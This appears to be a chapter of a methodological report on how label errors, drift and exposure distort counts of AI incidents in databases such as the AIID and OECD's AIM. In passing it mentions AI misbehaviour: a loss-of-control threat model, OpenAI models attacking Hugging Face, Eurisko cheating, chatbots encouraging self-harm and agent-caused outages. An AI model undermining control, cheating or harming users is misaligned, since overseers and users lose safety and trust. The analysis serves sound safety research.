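Sensitivity and the true share appear in the formula only as a product. In the example that product is 0.27, which could be 0.90 × 0.30 or 0.45 × 0.60, so the database may have caught 90 percent of 300 failures or 45 percent of 600. With a suitable specificity in each case, the auditor would see the same 410 entries and the same 140 mistakes.

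Doctors have the same difficulty with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so little is known about cancer among men below it.

Finding the missed cases requires a second list compiled without using the label. In *‘Caveat emptor’*, Fawcett, Young and colleagues (2019) used such a list for endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. It was a register of patients that a specialist team in Leeds had kept since 2006. Of 1,681 hospital admissions with an endocarditis code, 738 (44 percent) were real cases. Checking the coded records was enough to establish that, but the researchers needed the register to find another 263 cases, 26 percent of all real cases, that had no endocarditis code.

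Stricter coding would not have solved the problem. When Fawcett and colleagues counted only admissions with the most specific code as the main diagnosis, 82 percent were real cases, but the count included only 43 percent of all real cases.

The events discarded by the OECD's monitor, AIM, are an easy place to start looking for missed cases. The OECD says AIM's software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps 10 to 30. If 1 percent of the discarded events were real incidents, AIM would miss about ten a day, which is as many as it keeps at the low end of that range. Checking a random sample of the discarded events would show whether this happens, but it would not reveal failures that no newspaper reported or that reporters blamed on a person instead of the AI.

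For self-driving cars there is an outside list. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared AIID entries with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The AIID had at most four incidents a month and none in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the state received up to 22 reports a month. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant match either. (The dates given for the comparison span only 74 months, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

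Abraham and colleagues treat the state's reports as close to the truth. The reports are close to the truth about collisions, but in many of those a human driver runs into a self-driving car, and the AIID's but-for test would rightly exclude them. The weak correlation therefore reflects both missed cases and correct exclusions. It still shows that the AIID's monthly count is a poor guide to how often these cars crash.

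### Error rates that drift

Label errors distort a single year's count even when the error rate is constant, and a change in the rate can produce a false trend. Suppose that the 1,000 events again include 300 real failures, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The count of failures is then 340, made up of 270 real failures and 70 other events labeled as failures by mistake. The next year also has 300 real failures among 1,000 events, but specificity has fallen to 0.70. The number of mislabeled other events rises to 210 and the count to 480, a 41 percent increase with no change in the number of real failures.

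Labelling can change over time even when everyone involved is careful. Reporters may start to describe ordinary software as AI, or the people who run a database may change their methods for good reasons. The OECD's AIM switched to language models in November 2024, so a chart that crosses that date may join two different measurements. By the OECD's description, it relabelled only the older incidents and hazards it had already collected. This removes old false inclusions but may not recover cases that the older software rejected. If those cases are still missing, the earlier years will appear to have too few incidents compared with the later ones.

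The AI Incident Database (AIID) has also changed its counting rules, and it describes its criteria as adaptive and its set of rules as growing. In 2022 its review queue held a backlog of "issues", risks that had not yet led to a harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed listing these separately, and introduced "variants" for cases where one system produces many similar incidents. The October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor allows a broad campaign and the individual incidents within it to have separate entries. Both rules help people find things, but they also affect counts. Fifty similar failures may add fifty to the count if each is listed as an incident, but only one if they are grouped as variants. A harm within a campaign may now add two, because the campaign and the incident can each have an entry.

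Sometimes a category has no earlier figures because it is new. The FBI's internet-crime report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and it counted about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI. The lack of a matching figure for 2024 doesn't mean that fraudsters weren't using AI that year.

Drift of this kind has misled medical researchers. Fawcett and colleagues found that raw hospital codes overstated the growth of endocarditis twofold, partly because coding habits had changed. Doctors had been using such records to judge whether cutting back on preventive antibiotics before dental work had led to more infections.

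Sensitivity can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The researchers suspect that the loss of coverage is much the stronger of the two. If they are right, the AIID's growth understates the growth in harm. In the example with 340 labelled events, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60 would lower the count to 250, which would look like a 26 percent improvement in safety.

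### A real trend inside a larger count

False inclusions can also hide a trend. Let c stand for capability, set to 1 at the start, and suppose that some failures depend on it while others don't:

count = A × c^b + B

A is the starting number of failures that depend on capability, b sets how steeply they change with capability, and B is everything else in the count, such as harm from fixed formulas. With A = 50, B = 150 and b = 1, the starting count is 200. If capability doubles, the failures that depend on it double to 100, but the total rises only to 250, or by 25 percent.

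An analyst who fitted a single curve to the totals would estimate b at about 0.32 instead of 1. The dilution would also make an improvement look smaller. If doubling capability halved the failures that depend on it, the total would fall by only 12.5%, from 200 to 175.

B may also change. If newspapers began to call more ordinary software "AI" while models were improving, B could rise from 150 to 300 and take the total from 200 to 350, even with no change in the failures that depend on capability. A chart would then show incidents rising along with capability, although the whole increase came from labeling. Anyone testing whether failures grow with capability has to count A and B separately.

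### Counting failures per use

A further complication is exposure, meaning how much people use a system and so how many chances there are for harm. A fuller description of the count is:

recorded count = uses × failures per use × share recorded and correctly labelled + false inclusions

If use triples while failures per use fall by half, the number of failures rises by 50 percent even though each use has become safer. A regulator might respond to the increase in total failures, and an individual user to the lower risk per use.

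Abraham and colleagues could adjust for miles driven by self-driving cars in California, because companies there report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it could easily be due to chance. Even so, the flat count doesn't support a claim that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

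Few AI systems have a running measure of how much they are used. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used a proxy, the number of "stars" that people had given to eight popular code repositories on GitHub, counting older stars for less. The raw number of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after they adjusted for these stars and for public interest, the break in the trend came in March 2022. That date depends on how well stars track use. People can star a repository without ever making a deepfake, and a finished app can spread to millions of people who have never heard of GitHub.

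### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues built a framework based on separating harm from use. An analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts, abbreviated SORT: the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the countable *risk event*, and the *timeframe*. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources, and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst should give no estimate. The two trends together place the question in one of four categories.

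| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

Anything too uncertain to place in the grid is "unclassifiable". The categories describe direction, not size, so a problem can be "mitigating" while the number of people harmed grows.

The main test case concerned chatbots and self-harm. Among conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many did an AI system encourage those thoughts, or fail to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025? Mengesha and colleagues built the answer from published figures:

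1. They estimated weekly American users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States. The total rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every chatbot gave the number of relevant conversations.
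3. OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired replies in such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues took the rate as 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

These estimates contrast sharply with the number of matching entries in the two large databases.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
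| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times as many |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Undesired replies per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

On these estimates, harm grew much more slowly than the steep rise in the databases implies, and harm per conversation fell. The rise in the AIID looks even steeper if one adds up the people or conversations described in each entry, as the team's software did. That total went from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two 2025 entries that covered broad patterns rather than individual events. One of them concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

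The framework's result was "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6 percent, against 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "escalating". These weights depend on Mengesha and colleagues' assumption that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. If the factor for harm were three, the same method would give "mitigating" only about 39 percent and "unclassifiable" about 49 percent.

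The finding that conversations became safer also depends mainly on one input, the rate of undesired replies. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by that rate, so dividing harm by exposure mostly returns the rate itself. User numbers affect the result only by giving busier months more weight. The fall from 60 to 33 percent is therefore essentially OpenAI's report about its own models.

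Those rates come from conversations that OpenAI selected as "challenging". Chatbots probably do better in ordinary ones, which would make both 2.4 million and 4 million too high. The trend could still hold if replies in ordinary conversations improved at a similar pace, but the published figures don't establish that.

Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as ChatGPT did. Suppose that a third of the 2025 conversations were with those chatbots and that their rate of undesired replies stayed at 60 percent. Undesired replies would then total about 5.1 million, or 42 percent of all conversations. The overall rate would still have fallen from 60 percent, but by less.

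The framework works better where the data come from outside the company. For self-driving vehicles, Mengesha and colleagues used federal crash reports, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that self-driving mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They extrapolated the 2025 mileage by assuming that Waymo's share of it was the average of 49 and 68 percent. Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate between roughly 4.4 and 7.5, still below 9.4.

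That is good evidence of fewer reported crashes per mile, but the figure isn't a rate of model failures, because companies must report crashes no matter who caused them. The federal regulator also amended its reporting order in 2025, so the reporting criteria may have differed between the two years.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify three other questions about wrongful arrests after facial recognition, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, and deepfake investment scams. Exposure is especially hard to estimate for crime because attackers don't report their attempts and victims may not notice failed ones.

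### Which errors cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods measured in the same way. This is true of some stable biases. If a database always finds 40 percent of failures and includes nothing by mistake, an increase from 100 failures to 200 appears as 40 to 80. The database correctly shows that failures doubled, but it shows a rise of 40 instead of 100.

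A constant number of false inclusions has the opposite effect. In the capability example, the total rose by 50, matching the real increase, but the percentage increase was far too low. The rows of the table all apply to cases where real failures are increasing and there are no other errors.

| Error | Percentage change | Change in number |
|---|---|---|
| The database misses the same share of failures every year | Correct | Too small |
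| It adds the same number of false inclusions every year | Too small | Correct |
| False inclusions increase as ordinary software spreads | Too small or too large | Too large |
| The share of failures it misses changes | Wrong | Wrong |

Even labels with very good specificity can distort a percentage when real cases are rare. Cappelleri and Chambers give an example in which 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another respond to a treatment, a ratio of 2. With perfect sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, the observed ratio is 1.88. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* uses the same specificity and 90 percent sensitivity, but with true rates of 10 and 5 percent. The true ratio is still 2, but the observed ratio falls to 1.46, mostly because the cases are rarer.

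A changing error rate distorts trends more than a constant one. Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who got colleagues to wash their hands, used all deaths among new mothers as a stand-in for deaths from childbed fever. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* reports how much this could have affected one of his comparisons between two periods, which showed mortality falling by 8.0 percentage points. The corrected difference changed markedly only when the researchers let the error rate differ between the periods. Across all the scenarios they considered meaningful, it ranged from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0. Semmelweis's figures gave no sign of such a change in the error rate, but for AI incidents, changes in method and definition are documented.

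A database's overall error rate can change even if its error rate for each type of failure stays the same. Suppose a database finds 80 percent of robotaxi failures, which happen in public, but only 10 percent of failures by office agents, which happen in private. In the first year, each type has 100 failures and the database records 90 in total. In the second year, robotaxis again have 100 failures but office agents have 500, and the database records 130. Real failures have tripled, while recorded failures have risen by only 44 percent. This kind of error seems likely as language models move into private workplaces, and it would make failures appear to grow more slowly than they really do.

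A category's share of a total can fall even when its count rises. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which removes growth common to all the themes. But a theme that grew from 100 reports out of 400 to 150 out of 1,000 would fall from 25 to 15 percent of coverage. Many false inclusions in one theme would likewise lower the shares of the other 13, even if their counts stayed the same.

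When the error rates are unknown, an analyst can still publish a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose a database records 100 real failures one year and 150 the next, and each count could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percent of the true total. The true total was between 250 and 500 in the first year and between 375 and 750 in the second, so failures may have tripled or fallen by a quarter. To narrow that range, the analyst needs evidence that the share recorded stayed about the same, which a longer list of incidents can't provide.

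## Threat models and priorities built on incident counts

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where someone could stop it. For account theft through a support chatbot, it would include the thief, a model that a stranger can persuade, the written permission that lets the model change login details, and the missing second check. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for something similar, which it calls risk modelling. In a passage Hoffmann quotes, the code defines this as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise.

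An incident count can't supply those steps. Officials and researchers use counts earlier, to decide which threats to study first and how much to spend on each. A mislabeled incident can lead them to spend money on the wrong threat.

### From a count to a claim about safety

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, using data from the AI Incident Database (AIID). It also gives a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, from the OECD's monitor, AIM. Stanford HAI warns that the AIID leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events, but doesn't break down the total by cause. The chapter's first highlight presents the rise alongside a complaint that developers rarely publish results on safety benchmarks, so a reader could easily conclude that unreliable models explain the increase.

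The model's reliability was not the problem in two of the three incidents the chapter describes. In one, scammers used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in contact with him. In the other, criminals set up fake websites for Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer. The chapter explains that AI makes such copying easy but gives no evidence that anyone used it for these sites. Both incidents get the code "people". The third, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update relaxed its safety filters, gets both "learned model" and "people".

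*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating advanced AI, uses the same yearly totals as evidence of "AI safety failures" and treats their rise as a sign that safety checks are falling behind deployment. The checks may well be falling behind, but a total that includes romance scams can't show that they are. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which would be equally poor evidence that AI is getting safer.

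Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has contributions from more than 100 experts. They chart AIM's events involving AI-generated content to show that reports are rising, and add that systematic data on frequency and severity is limited. Their section on reliability uses benchmarks and individual cases instead of an incident count.

One of those cases may be mislabeled. A table of reliability problems in general-purpose AI lists "non-existent reduced fare policies for bereaved passengers" under hallucination. This is evidently the Air Canada case, although the airline said its chatbot predated generative AI. The argument in that section doesn't need the example, because the same row of the table includes invented legal precedents. But a reference work for governments now uses a small-claims case in which nobody examined the software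 as evidence about general-purpose AI.

Bengio and colleagues model the threat of loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, without counting incidents. They look for a system capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. They divide the last condition into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. People can intervene on each condition. The assessment came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anyone ranking threats by past incidents at the time would probably have put such an attack near the bottom.

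### One database, two rankings

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses software to assign each AIID incident to one of seven risk domains. According to MIT, the results have informed reporting in Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report. In one version, 35 percent of incidents fell under "malicious actors" and 22 percent under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". For 2025 alone, malicious actors accounted for 57 percent. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

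In the CSET report on mechanisms of harm, Hoffmann found a different order, with "AI failures" the largest class at 89 of 200 randomly sampled AIID incidents (44.5 percent). Hoffmann also found that most incidents were unintentional, whereas the MIT page classed 51 percent as intentional. Both used a database of about 1,200 incidents, so a large difference in the underlying record is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

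The categories explain much of the misclassification. MIT's domains mix kinds of actor, kinds of harm and kinds of fault, but the classification software can assign only one domain to each incident. If a faulty face match leads police to wrongly arrest a Black man, the incident could count as discrimination or as a system failure. Hoffmann's class of AI failures includes errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias, and an incident can belong to several classes. In doubtful cases, Hoffmann assumes that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

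A minister who read the MIT page might reasonably fund fraud prevention, and one who read Hoffmann might fund better testing, but neither would know how many of the failures came from learned models.

The name of MIT's second domain could also lead someone worried about models that pursue their own goals to mistake the 22 percent for evidence of that. Another page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the overwhelming majority of the domain's incidents fall under "lack of capability or robustness", which roughly means that the system wasn't good enough for the job.

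According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud rose every year. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022. An increase that large would reduce the other categories' shares even if their counts stayed the same.

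Many of the fraud entries also don't identify the developer of the AI tool, which a threat model needs. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. The AIID editor Daniel Atherton explained that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, news reports name Meta but not the tools that produced the scam. An analyst can learn from such reports where victims encountered the fraud, but not which developer's safeguards might have prevented it.

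The share of incidents that the tracker labels "high risk" under the EU AI Act has also changed. It was 35 percent in the version with the 35 percent figure for malicious actors, and it is 26 percent in the current version from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The two percentages alone don't show whether the incidents changed or the labelling did. In MIT's small accuracy test, this label was especially hard to assign. With the original instructions, four of the eight language models agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict, although the model then in use was not one of the four. The team rewrote the instructions and planned to relabel the whole database.

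### Six mechanisms and four codes

Hoffmann worked in two stages. CSET had already annotated more than 200 incidents, and Hoffmann looked for recurring patterns in the "chain of harm", the events that lead from an AI system's deployment to the injury. This produced six mechanisms, of which the first three are intentional:

- *Harm by design*: the developer builds a system to do harm.
- *Misuse*: a user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions.
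- *Attacks on AI systems*: a cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully or stop working.
- *AI failures*: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output.
- *Failures of human oversight*: the people supervising a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes.
- *Integration harm*: a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it.

The second stage used a random sample of 200 incidents to check whether the mechanisms still fitted. CSET had not chosen the earlier incidents at random, and the AIID had grown by more than half since 2023. Because the sample was random, 89 out of 200 is a fair estimate for the database, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 38 to 51 percent. The estimate doesn't extend to incidents outside the database because, as Hoffmann acknowledges, journalists favour events that attract attention. Hoffmann reports no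 measure of how often a second coder would have agreed.

In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether the system was designed to cause harm or was misused. A government can ban an app built to make fake nude pictures, but a ban doesn't help if people are making them with a general image generator. In that case, the generator's developer needs better safeguards.

None of the mechanisms records whether the system learned from data. The table adds the four codes to some of Hoffmann's named examples.

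| Example | Hoffmann's mechanism | Codes | What might have stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas's home-care formula | AI failure | Rules; people | Testing it on known patients, and a working appeal |
| COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending | AI failure | Cannot tell; people | Disclosing the formula and comparing error rates by race |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | AI failure | Learned model; people | Better evaluation, and other evidence before an arrest |
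| Voice checks on English tests | Failure of human oversight | Learned model; people | Measuring false alarms before anyone lost a visa |
| NarxCare, a score for the risk of opioid misuse | Failure of human oversight | Cannot tell; people | Protecting doctors who overrule the score |
| Mass reporting of TikTok posts | Misuse | Rules; people | Reviewing posts before removal |
| Starbucks's shift scheduling | Integration harm | People; cannot tell | A minimum notice period for shifts |
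| "Nudify" apps | Harm by design | People | Banning the apps |

COMPAS falls under "cannot tell" because the weights in such a score can be fitted to data or chosen by hand, and its maker has kept the formula secret. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. In the TikTok case, trolls exploited what looks like a written threshold. Hoffmann says software sometimes removed a post once enough users had reported it, whether or not it broke the rules.

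In the English-test case, the voice software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, yet reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas on that basis. The high flag rate should have made the reviewers suspect the software. For this incident, the code "people" is at least as important as "learned model".

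Hoffmann infers from the 89 AI failures that organisations keep deploying AI for purposes it can't yet reliably serve. That plausibly explains the mistaken face matches. It fits the Arkansas case less well, because computers can apply a formula reliably and the formula itself contained mistakes. Until someone recodes the 89 failures, nobody can know how many resemble the Arkansas case. Hoffmann considers capability a weak predictor of harm, partly because several of the named tools are simple and do only one job.

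### Why the remedy depends on the cause

A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same input. Reviewers can read it, run old cases through it and correct a mistake for everyone at once. Such a review would probably have caught the errors in Arkansas, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, where officials needed to heed their lawyers.

When people cause the harm, training helps only if they had a fair chance to act differently. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, found many crashes in which a car's driver assistance had handed control back less than a second before impact. Training cannot teach a driver to respond that quickly, so the remedy is a better interface. Doctors in many American states must consult NarxCare before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states police can search its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow its score even when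 a patient needs the medicine. Changing the law would help these doctors more than training on the limits of algorithms.

Well-meant help for supervisors can fail. Hoffmann cites studies in which explanations of an AI system's output made people's biases worse, and others in which people who knew more about AI distrusted it too much and made less accurate decisions. The code "people" also covers criminals, and the response to them is policing and limits on access instead of training, so a threat model has to specify which people it covers.

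Engineers can't fix a learned model by correcting a faulty line of code. They can retrain it or filter its output, but Hoffmann notes that a defence against one attack often doesn't work against similar ones, and may make the model worse at legitimate tasks. A filter that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably block some ordinary emails too. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the available techniques make errors less frequent but can't make models reliable enough for critical uses. Developers therefore have to keep evaluating models before release and monitoring them afterwards.

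The best remedy for an incident doesn't always address its cause. For the Kiro outage at Amazon, tightening permissions would have been much easier than improving the model. But if Amazon's engineers recorded only the access error, they might never test whether the agent makes the same choice elsewhere.

### A budget that changes with the coding

Mengesha and colleagues match each of their four categories to a level of response. An "escalating" problem needs urgent attention, including research into what drives it, while for a "receding" one the current strategy may be enough. This helps a regulator decide how quickly to act, but to choose between programmes, the regulator also needs to know the cause.

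Suppose a regulator can afford one of three programmes, and each would prevent half the incidents with the cause it targets. A database has 100 incidents, each assigned one main cause for simplicity: 60 are labelled as AI failures, 30 as human error and 10 as faults in written rules. Auditors then find that only 20 of the 60 incidents labelled as AI failures came from learned models, while 24 came from written rules and 16 from human error.

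| Programme | Prevented, by the original labels | Prevented, after the audit | Prevented, if the database also misses three in four model failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating and monitoring learned models | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Training and interface design | 15 | 23 | 23 |
| Reviewing written rules and their legal basis | 5 | 17 | 17 |

The audit moves model evaluation from first place to last. But if the database has also missed three out of four failures of learned models, the true number is 80 instead of 20, and evaluation returns to first place. In that case, a regulator who removed only the false inclusions would set worse priorities than one who corrected nothing.

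The example also treats every incident as equally harmful. Moffatt's refund and Robodebt each count as one entry, but Robodebt raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. If a review of government formulas had a 1 percent chance of preventing another scheme of that size, it would spare 4,000 people on average. The regulator also should not add up the results of two programmes, because many real incidents have more than one necessary cause, so the total could count the same incident twice.

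### The argument for broad labels

The technique a system uses may matter little to the person it harms. Disabled people in Arkansas lost their care whether or not the program had learned from data, and the tribunal in Moffatt's case held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Hoffmann recommends that organisations offer complaint procedures in which a human reviews the decision, because only people with enough resources can go to court. Such a procedure would be equally useful whether the decision came from a bad formula or a bad model.

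Narrow definitions can also let organisations that use simple tools escape scrutiny. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems probably wouldn't apply to Robodebt's formula. An agency could replace a learned model with a crude points system, avoid those duties and treat people worse. Requiring proof of machine learning to include an incident in a collection would also reward secrecy, because the maker of COMPAS could have kept its product out by declining to explain it.

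The AIAAIC Repository avoids this problem by deliberately covering algorithms and automation as well as AI. This breadth lets researchers find patterns that don't depend on the software. In both Arkansas and Australia, officials let a formula replace individual judgement, made its results hard to contest and were slow to act on complaints. The same failures could occur with a learned model. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* proposes shared definitions but leaves each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address, so a government can choose a broad scope.

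In their 2022 paper *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues object that debates about AI policy and ethics tend to assume deployed systems work, when many don't do what their sellers promise. They distinguish four kinds of failure: attempts at impossible tasks, such as reading criminal tendencies from a face; engineering mistakes; failures that appear after deployment; and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do. A buyer or consumer-protection agency can often test whether a product works without knowing what technique it uses.

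This supports collecting many kinds of failure, but not giving them all the same label, because a company can repair an engineering mistake but should withdraw a product that attempts the impossible.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses a broad collection of 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from AIAAIC, the AIID and AIM. In recent years the most prominent failure was a breach of what people expect in a particular setting, for example about supervision, consent or suitability for a child's age. A school can act on that finding without knowing how each product works. The study cautions that alarming, visible harms are more likely to become public than slow ones such as dependence on a chatbot, so a school shouldn't base its priorities on the ranking of failures alone.

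### A broad collection with a separate field for cause

A database could use broad criteria for including incidents and record their causes separately, with more than one cause code where needed and the evidence for each. Ten cases from earlier sections provide a small test: the Boeing crashes, Arkansas, Robodebt, the Uber crash in Tempe, the Baltimore County alert, Air Canada, Cursor, PocketOS, Kiro and Hugging Face.

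An ombudsman looking for harm from automated systems would find all ten incidents. An engineer studying learned models would filter by cause and get five clear cases (Tempe, Baltimore County, Cursor, PocketOS and Hugging Face) and two doubtful ones (Air Canada and Kiro). The filter would exclude the Boeing crashes, Arkansas and Robodebt, but they would stay in the database for the ombudsman. The engineer could then report that learned models contributed to between five and seven of the ten.

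That is a good result for both the ombudsman and the engineer, but these cases are unusually well documented. The same codes gave a range of two to seven for the AIID's first ten entries. That range would still serve the ombudsman well. It reflects the real uncertainty, but it would be too wide for the engineer to set a budget.

The AIID's CSET and GMF codes already come close to this arrangement, but Stanford HAI still charted the undivided total. CSET had stopped coding by 2025, so none of that year's 362 incidents has a CSET code. A cause field is useful only if someone keeps filling it in and revises it when new evidence emerges from an inquiry or a company's logs. The database's staff would also have to publish the range next to the total, because hurried readers will copy whatever number is on the chart.

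Companies might dispute how their incidents are coded, but they would gain less by doing so than under a narrow definition. If a deployer proved that its program was a fixed formula, the code would change from "cannot tell" to "rules", but the incident would stay on record.

The field can't help with a failure that never enters the database. The ombudsman may still hear about it through a complaint, but the engineer would need the system's logs or tests of the model itself to find it.

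## Whether failures grow with capability

Researchers have used lists of past incidents to reach different conclusions about whether AI failures grow with capability. In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI advanced. In 2025 Hoffmann concluded that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Both lists mix failures of learned models with those of fixed formulas and human decisions, and neither measures how capable the systems were or how much people used them.

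Experiments avoid some of these problems because a researcher can give the same task to a weaker and a stronger model. In these experiments, some failures become rarer as models improve, while others persist, change form or appear for the first time.

### Yampolskiy's timeline

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 failures between 1959 and 2016. (The second author seems to be a joke credit for Microsoft's spelling checker.) To be included, a failure had to come from the intelligence that the system was designed to show, be the first of its kind, and not result from hacking or any other deliberate act.

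They knew that some incidents are wrongly counted as AI failures. They write that most of the failures that media reports attribute to AI turn out to have other causes, and that on the most extreme reading, any program with an "if statement" is AI and all its bugs are AI failures.

Their argument has five steps:

1. The timeline shows an exponential trend, with ten of the 16 failures in 2015 and 2016.
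2. AI became more capable over the same period.
3. An AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it.
4. A general AI could do everything that narrow AIs do, so it would share all their failures and add new ones.
5. Failures will therefore become more frequent and more severe in proportion to capability.

The table applies the four codes to the entries, going by the best-known public accounts of each. Several of the codes are debatable.

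| Year | Entry | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver could not solve real-world problems | Rules | Programmers wrote its search procedure |
| 1982 | A program for making discoveries found a way to cheat | Depends on the definition | Eurisko rewrote its own rules, starting from ones that a person wrote |
| 1983 | A Soviet warning system reported a nuclear attack | Rules | Conventional detection software misread sunlight on clouds |
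| 2010 | Trading software caused a "flash crash" | Rules; people | Most of the programs traded on instructions that their owners had set |
| 2011 | A phone assistant took "call me an ambulance" as a nickname | Cannot tell | A written template may have matched the words "call me" |
| 2013 | Image networks saw objects in visual noise | Learned model | Researchers made the images as a test |
| 2015 | An email tool suggested inappropriate replies | Learned model | Google noticed the problem in a prototype |
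| 2015 | A factory robot killed a worker | Rules; people | The robot made programmed movements, and Volkswagen initially blamed human error |
| 2015 | Photo software labelled Black people as gorillas | Learned model | The classifier had learned its categories from examples |
| 2015 | A children's video app showed unsuitable material | People; cannot tell | This is also the AIID's Incident 1 |
| 2016 | A score for predicting reoffending "acted racist" | Cannot tell; people | The formula of COMPAS is secret |
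| 2016 | Video-game characters "designed" superweapons | Rules | The game's developer blamed a networking fault that merged the properties of weapons |
| 2016 | A patrol robot collided with a child | Cannot tell | Public accounts don't establish what its software did |
| 2016 | A champion-level Go program lost a game | Learned model | AlphaGo lost one game of a match that it won |
| 2016 | A "self driving car" had a fatal crash | Learned model; people | Tesla's driver assistance missed a lorry, and the driver did not brake |
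| 2016 | The chatbot Tay became abusive | Learned model; people | Some users set out to corrupt it |

Six entries clearly involve a learned model, five come under "rules", and the other five could be classed as either, so learned models account for six to eleven of the 16. Of the six clear cases, only the photo labels, the Tesla crash and Tay harmed anyone outside a test, a prototype or a game.

Two entries also seem to break the paper's own rules. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that accidents with industrial robots are not a direct consequence of the robots' intelligence, but they include the factory death. They also say they exclude intentional causes, but include Tay.

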